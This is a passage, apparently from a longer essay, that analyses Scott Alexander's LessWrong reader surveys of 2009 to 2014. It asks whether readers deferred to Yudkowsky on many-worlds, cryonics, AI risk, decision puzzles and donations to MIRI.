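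Bostrom already had a doctorate and a fellowship at Oxford when he published the paperclip example in 2003, but hardly anyone outside the community noticed. His credentials were not enough to make people care about superhuman AI while it still seemed very far away.

Still, academic standing could make a difference before the boom. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published a long paper on the intelligence explosion in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, drawing on Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky. The journal then published more than twenty replies, by Daniel Dennett and other well-known academics. Yudkowsky had been making much the same argument for a decade without getting a similar response from philosophers. A respectable publisher helped him too. He had no academic post, but Oxford University Press published his 2008 chapter, which earned him a place in Russell and Norvig's textbook.

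Style is harder to separate from credentials, because universities teach it. Bostrom wrote in his preface, "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong." He defined his terms, set out the alternatives and did not ask readers to give up their trust in science. He did not need to defend cryonics or the many-worlds interpretation to explain the danger from AI. Yudkowsky's essays had tied these subjects together, so a skeptic who disliked one could easily dismiss the rest. A self-taught writer who wrote like Bostrom might have done much better than Yudkowsky, though probably with fewer devoted fans.

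Bostrom was an insider who had not come across these ideas independently. He had sponsored Yudkowsky's blog and published his chapters, and people from the institute had discussed drafts of Bostrom's work. Yudkowsky had also prepared part of the audience for Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In September 2014 Katja Grace, who worked with MIRI, began leading a weekly LessWrong reading group on the book. Members often linked to the essays where they had first met the arguments.

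## What the reader surveys of 2009 to 2014 show

Most people who read LessWrong rarely or never wrote there, so the comment threads don't show whether they trusted Yudkowsky more than the members who argued with him did, or cared less about him. The best evidence about these readers comes from a questionnaire that Scott Alexander ran in 2009 and every year from 2011 to 2014. In 2012, 545 of the 1,185 people whose answers he tabulated had never posted a comment.

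### Who answered

Alexander announced each survey on LessWrong, and anyone who saw the announcement could take part. He received 166 responses in 2009, 1,090 in 2011, 1,195 in 2012, 1,636 in 2013 and 1,503 in 2014. He asked respondents about their age, education, work and politics, then asked them to estimate the probability of various disputed claims. Later surveys also had long optional sections. He published most of the answers for download, so other members could check his work and run their own comparisons. Ozy Brennan helped with the data in 2013 and 2014.

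The respondents volunteered, so they were not a random sample. In 2012 Alexander found that some people very close to the community hadn't heard of the survey until he told them. One mostly used a chat room, and another mostly went to meetups. By one member's count, about 1,390 people had written at least ten comments on the site by then, but only 622 of the respondents had ever commented.

Some of the missing commenters had probably left because they disagreed with what they read. Without them, the audience looks more inclined to agree than it was, as Yudkowsky's account of evaporative cooling would predict. Insiders, who were closest to Yudkowsky, are also missing, which may have the opposite effect. The surveys are therefore much better evidence about ordinary readers than about his circle.

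The published percentages also contain errors. *2011 Survey Results* lists the 234 people who had only glanced at the Sequences as 32.5 percent of respondents, but 234 out of 1,090 is 21.5 percent.

Yudkowsky, who had never attended high school, was writing mostly for graduates. In 2012, 725 respondents (61 percent) had at least a bachelor's degree, including 192 with master's degrees, 71 with doctorates and 24 with professional degrees such as law or medicine. Half of the respondents were 26 or younger and 40 percent were students, so many of those without a degree were probably still working toward one.

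Few of them had studied his subject, however. In the survey, 39 gave AI as their profession and 66 gave physics, compared with 344 in practical computing. An engineering degree may make someone confident enough to judge an argument about superhuman AI, but it doesn't teach them enough to check it.

### What deference would predict

If most readers believed things because Yudkowsky did, they would give high probabilities to the claims he defended most confidently, and their answers would be close together. They would agree with him about equally often on every subject, even where his view offended their own sense of right and wrong. Those who agreed with him about physics would also tend to agree with him about cryonics, although the subjects are unrelated. Agreement would increase with time on the site, and technical training would make little difference. If readers also felt bound to follow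 his recommendations, a large share would have signed up for cryonics and donated to his institute.

In 2012 about a quarter of survey respondents had read nearly all of Yudkowsky's Sequences, the typical respondent had read about half, and a tenth had never looked at them. Most readers therefore knew a good deal about his views, which they needed to know to defer to him.

The table shows how the main answers changed over the years. The most likely catastrophe is the one respondents thought most likely to kill more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100.

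| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had read nearly all the Sequences | – | 23% | 26% | 26% | 28% |
| Mean probability of many-worlds | 56% | 57% | 52% | 50% | 48% |
| Median probability that cryonics works | 10% | 10% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Had signed up for cryonics | 3 people | 47 | 44 | 66 | 64 |
| Named unfriendly AI as likeliest catastrophe | – | 17% | 14% | 14% | 16% |
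| Had a bachelor's degree or higher | – | 60% | 61% | 61% | 65% |

### Physics, freezing and the end of the world

Yudkowsky had called the many-worlds interpretation a slam-dunk. In 2012 his readers gave it a mean probability of 51.6 percent. A quarter put it at 25 percent or lower, and another quarter at 80 percent or higher. The mean then gradually fell, although the share of respondents who had read nearly all the Sequences rose slightly.

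An average near 50 percent doesn't show that the essays had no effect. Most people outside physics have no opinion on the question, and someone who knows nothing about it may write 50. But readers who were copying Yudkowsky would have written something well above 90.

Cryonics is a better test because Yudkowsky recommended an action as well as a belief. In January 2010 he wrote that parents who don't sign their children up for it are lousy parents. Survey respondents estimated the probability that an average person frozen today would one day be successfully revived. The median estimate in 2012 was 8 percent. The mean was higher, at 18.5 percent, because a minority were much more hopeful. Only 44 people (3.7 percent) had signed up. Another 275 didn't want to, 472 were still thinking about it, and 178 answered that they were procrastinating.

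Perhaps two thousand people worldwide had signed up for cryonics at the time. With 44 among nearly 1,200 respondents, LessWrong's readers were thousands of times more likely to have done so than the general public. Yudkowsky and the site had clearly influenced some of them, although cryonics had also been popular among the Extropians before either came along. But 44 out of nearly 1,200 would be a very low rate of compliance with a command.

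The danger that mattered most to Yudkowsky was unfriendly AI, which 160 respondents (13.5 percent) named as the most likely catastrophe. An engineered pandemic came first with 272 (23 percent), and environmental collapse was slightly ahead of AI. This understates the concern about AI, because a person could think a pandemic more likely and still worry more about AI, which might leave no survivors. Even so, readers who took their ranking of dangers from Yudkowsky would have put AI first.

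In 2009, when the audience was smaller and closer to its origins on Overcoming Bias, Alexander asked whether people accepted Yudkowsky's or Robin Hanson's version of the Singularity. Of the 114 who had an opinion, 85 (75 percent) chose Yudkowsky's, although Hanson had a doctorate and Yudkowsky didn't. Another 52 respondents didn't choose. Alexander also listed ordinary consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong, and Yudkowsky's version of it as separate answers. Consequentialists divided about evenly between the two, and many complained that they didn't know what Yudkowsky's version was.

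In 2014 Alexander asked readers to rate MIRI from 1 to 5. The average was 3.9 for its mission and 3.2 for its effectiveness, while devoted followers would have rated both near the top. They mostly approved of the cause but thought the organization was doing a middling job. Holden Karnofsky's admirers on the site had been saying something similar since 2012.

### Two puzzles on which he had taken a side

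Two questions in the 2012 survey came from thought experiments that Yudkowsky had discussed at length, and he had given a definite answer to each.

In Newcomb's problem, a being that predicts people's choices very reliably offers you two boxes. You can take both or only the closed one. The open box contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the being predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. It made its prediction and filled the boxes before you choose. If it is right 99 percent of the time, people who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000. But whatever the closed box contains, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. Yudkowsky argued for taking only the closed box, because a rational person should end up with the million.

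Most of his surveyed readers agreed with him about Newcomb's problem. In 2012, 726 of 1,183 respondents (61.4 percent) said they would take one box and 78 (6.6 percent) said they would take both. The rest were unsure, didn't understand the problem or skipped it. Among those who chose either answer, 90 percent would take one box, and the figure was the same in 2013.

Professional philosophers leaned the other way. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, surveyed 3,226 people in November 2009, including 1,803 who taught philosophy or held doctorates. Among professors at leading departments, about 31 percent favored taking both boxes and 21 percent favored taking one. Many of the others were undecided or didn't know the problem well enough to answer. Of the professors who chose a side, about 40 percent favored one box, as Yudkowsky did.

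Deference could explain a gap that large, but so could other things. Readers may have been persuaded by the argument for one box itself, which takes a paragraph to state and which any reader can follow. LessWrong also attracted programmers, who can easily picture a predictor that runs a copy of their own decision procedure. They might have favored one box before they had heard of Yudkowsky. Alexander did not ask what respondents had thought when they first met the problem, so the surveys cannot separate these explanations.

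Yudkowsky had asked readers to choose between torturing one person for fifty years and putting a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eyes of an enormous number of people, far more than could fit in the universe. He chose the torture, reasoning that a tiny harm multiplied by a large enough number outweighs any single harm. In the 2012 survey, 261 respondents (22.1 percent) agreed with him and 435 (36.8 percent) chose the dust specks. Most of the rest were unsure or gave no answer.

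The same readers answered both questions, and the same writer had argued for an answer to each. The readers had an unusually good reason to accept his conclusion about torture, since 62 percent of them called themselves consequentialists. Among those who took a side on each question, 90 percent agreed with him on Newcomb's problem and 37.5 percent on torture versus dust specks. General deference to him cannot explain that difference. The simplest explanation is that readers compared his conclusions with their own intuitions and rejected one that they found monstrous. Some may still have deferred on Newcomb's problem, where they gave up nothing by agreeing.

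This bears on DUTY. If readers had felt that they owed Yudkowsky agreement, it would have shown in their responses to his least popular conclusions, because people don't need a sense of duty to accept conclusions they already like. The survey was anonymous, so it shows what people privately believed, not what they felt free to say in public. But they also disagreed with him openly. Alexander invited respondents to describe LessWrong in 140 characters and published a sample, in which seven descriptions mention a cult. They range from "Eliezer Yudkowsky personality cult" to "Not a cult at all", and one person wrote, "They're kind of like a cult, but that doesn't make them wrong." Several were surely joking. Alexander printed them without defending Yudkowsky, and the people who wrote them had just spent much of an evening on the site's questionnaire.

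### Why long-standing members agreed more

Alexander found in 2009 and again in 2012 that people who had been in the community longer agreed more with Yudkowsky about many-worlds. In a comment on *2011 Survey Results*, a member combined karma, time in the community and reading of the Sequences into a measure of involvement for 822 respondents. More involved respondents gave many-worlds a higher probability and more often named unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe.

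At least three processes could produce this pattern. The first is persuasion, if members read the essays and found the argument sound. The second is selection, if readers who thought the quantum essays foolish stopped visiting. Believers would then make up a larger share of those who stayed, even if nobody had changed their mind. The third is deference, if members came to trust Yudkowsky enough to take his word about physics.

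In 2012 Alexander asked respondents whether they could solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, and 175 said they could. They gave the many-worlds interpretation an average probability of 54.3 percent, and the others gave it 51.3 percent. If the ability made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26). The plausible range for the true gap, calculated from that p-value, runs from about 2 points in the opposite direction to about 8 points in this one.

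Deference would produce roughly this result, because someone who takes a writer's word doesn't need the mathematics. But persuasion could produce it too. Yudkowsky argued mainly that a theory without collapse is simpler, and knowing how to solve the equation doesn't help a reader decide how much simplicity should count. The result is evidence against the flattering account that readers who knew the physics had checked the essays and been convinced, while the others held back.

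If readers were deferring to Yudkowsky, unrelated beliefs that he held should also go together among them, and to some extent they did. In 2014 people who gave many-worlds a high probability tended to approve of MIRI's mission, but the correlation was a weak 0.26, which means that one answer accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in the other. In their results, Alexander and Brennan described an "Agrees with the Sequences Factor" that also included cryonics and atheism.

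The cluster also included ideas that Yudkowsky never championed, such as the suggestion that we live in a computer simulation, which readers would associate with Nick Bostrom. The simulation idea's correlation with many-worlds was 0.18, almost the same as the 0.20 between many-worlds and cryonics. A general taste for ideas that sound like science fiction would explain much of this without any deference to Yudkowsky.

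Long membership was also not linked to members' views as consistently as deference would require. In 2011 the more involved members were more confident about global warming, a subject on which Yudkowsky had told people to trust the experts, but less confident about cryonics. In 2013 Brennan calculated about 800 correlations and kept those that would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. By that standard, time in the community did not correlate with anything of interest, and the published results suggested that it does not change people's views.

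Selection probably accounts for a good part of the agreement on many-worlds, because a reader who dislikes a few dozen essays on quantum physics has a reason to leave. Measuring how much would have required asking the same people the same questions when they arrived and again years later. Alexander's surveys were anonymous, each recorded opinions at one point in time, and turnover between them was high. In 2012 he estimated that about 500 of his roughly 1,200 respondents had also taken the previous year's survey.

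### Could readers judge for themselves?

Some questions in the 2012 survey tested reasoning directly. In one, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married, George is not, and Anne may or may not be. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people say there isn't enough information, and only 13 percent of students in a Canadian study got it right.

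A member who analyzed the answers found that 31 percent of the least involved third of LessWrong's readers solved the problem, compared with 58 percent of the most involved third. Adjusting for intelligence test and college entrance scores barely reduced the gap. On a problem about chance variation in small samples, 75 percent of the less involved readers and 93 percent of the more involved answered correctly, compared with 22 percent of participants in the original experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

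These results support the idea that many readers could follow and check the essays on reasoning, but they don't prove that the essays taught readers this skill. People who enjoy such puzzles may have stayed longer, and readers of the Sequences had already seen many problems from the same psychological literature.

Readers were much worse at judging how much they knew. In 2012 Alexander asked them to guess the year of Thomas Bayes's birth to within 20 years and to say how confident they were. Those who were about 50 percent confident were right 17 percent of the time, and some 210 established members did no better than the rest. Commenters objected that everyone had answered the same question and so made the same mistake, since Bayes was born in 1701, earlier than most people would guess. The objection is sound, but a different question gave a similar result in 2013. Alexander asked readers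 for a range they were 90 percent sure contained a particular figure, and only 346 of 647 ranges (53 percent) did.

People need this second skill at least as much as the first when deciding whether to trust their own judgment of an argument. The surveys show no sign that years of reading Yudkowsky had improved it.

### Newcomers and veterans

In 2014 Alexander used the latest survey to answer a common jibe that people who claim to be rational must be gullible if so many sign up for cryonics. He compared 93 newcomers, who had been in the community for less than six months and had no karma, with 134 veterans, who had been there for more than two years and had over 1,000 karma. Only 20 of the newcomers had read even a quarter of the Sequences, while two-thirds of the veterans had read practically all of them.

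| | 93 newcomers | 134 veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in the community | 1.3 months | 4.5 years |
| Mean probability that cryonics works | 21% | 15% |
| Had signed up | 0% | 13% |
| Rejected the idea of signing up | 48% | 25% |

The veterans thought cryonics less likely to work than the newcomers did, yet they were much more likely to have signed up. If they had learned their beliefs from Yudkowsky, they should have been more hopeful than the newcomers. The six-point difference was only marginally significant, but the previous survey had found a difference in the same direction, with 15 percent for newcomers and 12 percent for veterans. The earlier result is weaker confirmation than it seems, because some of the veterans must have answered both surveys.

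Alexander's explanation was that veterans had learned to take ideas seriously. He imagined a lottery whose incompetent organizer sells only ten tickets, at $1 each, for a prize of $1 million. One man works out that a ticket is worth $100,000 on average but walks away because he believes only fools play lotteries. Another does the same sum and buys all ten tickets. The second man may be no more optimistic about his chances than the first, but he acts on the number. Similarly, a person who puts the chance of revival at 15 percent may think a second life well worth the price.

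The 2011 answers fit this account. Among 36 people who had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork, 39 percent gave it less than a 10 percent chance of working. People still considering it were the most hopeful group.

But the comparison has weaknesses that Alexander did not discuss. Signing up usually involves a life insurance policy and a lot of paperwork, so it is not surprising that nobody had done it after an average of 1.3 months. The veterans had also had years to finish their studies and earn a salary. Members needed upvotes from other readers to reach 1,000 karma, which favored people whose views were already popular on the site. Veterans were also more likely to have friends who had signed up, which makes a strange decision feel normal.

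These people acted without much confidence, which matters for COMMAND. Someone who signs up for a procedure that he thinks will probably fail might be doing it because Yudkowsky said so, but he might equally be following his own judgment and making a bet he considers good. About 17 of the veterans had signed up and some 117 had not, including a quarter who rejected the idea outright. They had spent an average of four and a half years in a community whose founder thought refusal foolish, and had kept their standing there.

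### Who gave the money

Alexander also asked how much people had given in the past year to the Singularity Institute and CFAR. In 2012, 961 people answered, and the mean was $309.30. Together they had given

961 × $309.30 ≈ $297,000.

At least 720 of the 961 respondents had given nothing, since the 75th percentile was zero. The mean of $309 therefore reflects donations from at most about 240 people.

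The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread, was $3,921, nearly thirteen times the mean. Six gifts of about $50,000 each, and nothing from anyone else, would produce almost exactly the same mean and standard deviation. The real gifts were surely less equal, but given these two figures, the largest must have been between about $50,000 and $122,000. One respondent therefore gave at least a sixth of the total, unless he mistyped his answer.

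Later surveys showed the same pattern. The mean donation was $307 in 2013 and $512 in 2014, and in each year at least three-quarters of respondents gave nothing. The institute's own list of large donors also suggests that it depended on a handful of people rather than on ordinary readers.

Low incomes explain some of this. The median income among respondents who reported one in 2012 was $35,000, and the median gift to all charities was $30. Readers who gave almost nothing to any charity were not rejecting Yudkowsky's appeals in particular. Still, they could have given $10, and his institute had been asking LessWrong's readers for money for years.

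In the 2013 survey, Alexander asked whether people considered themselves effective altruists, meaning members of a movement that tries to find the charities that do the most good for each dollar. The 412 who said yes and reported their donations had given an average of $800 to MIRI and CFAR, and the 853 others had given an average of $53, so the effective altruists supplied nearly nine-tenths of the money. They had also given an average of about $1,700 to other causes, more than twice what they gave to the two rationalist charities.

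These donors seem to have started with a commitment to giving and then judged MIRI to be one of several good uses for their money. Followers obeying a leader would probably have put his cause first. A few very large gifts dominate these averages too, so they are a poor guide to the typical effective altruist, who was young and gave little or nothing.
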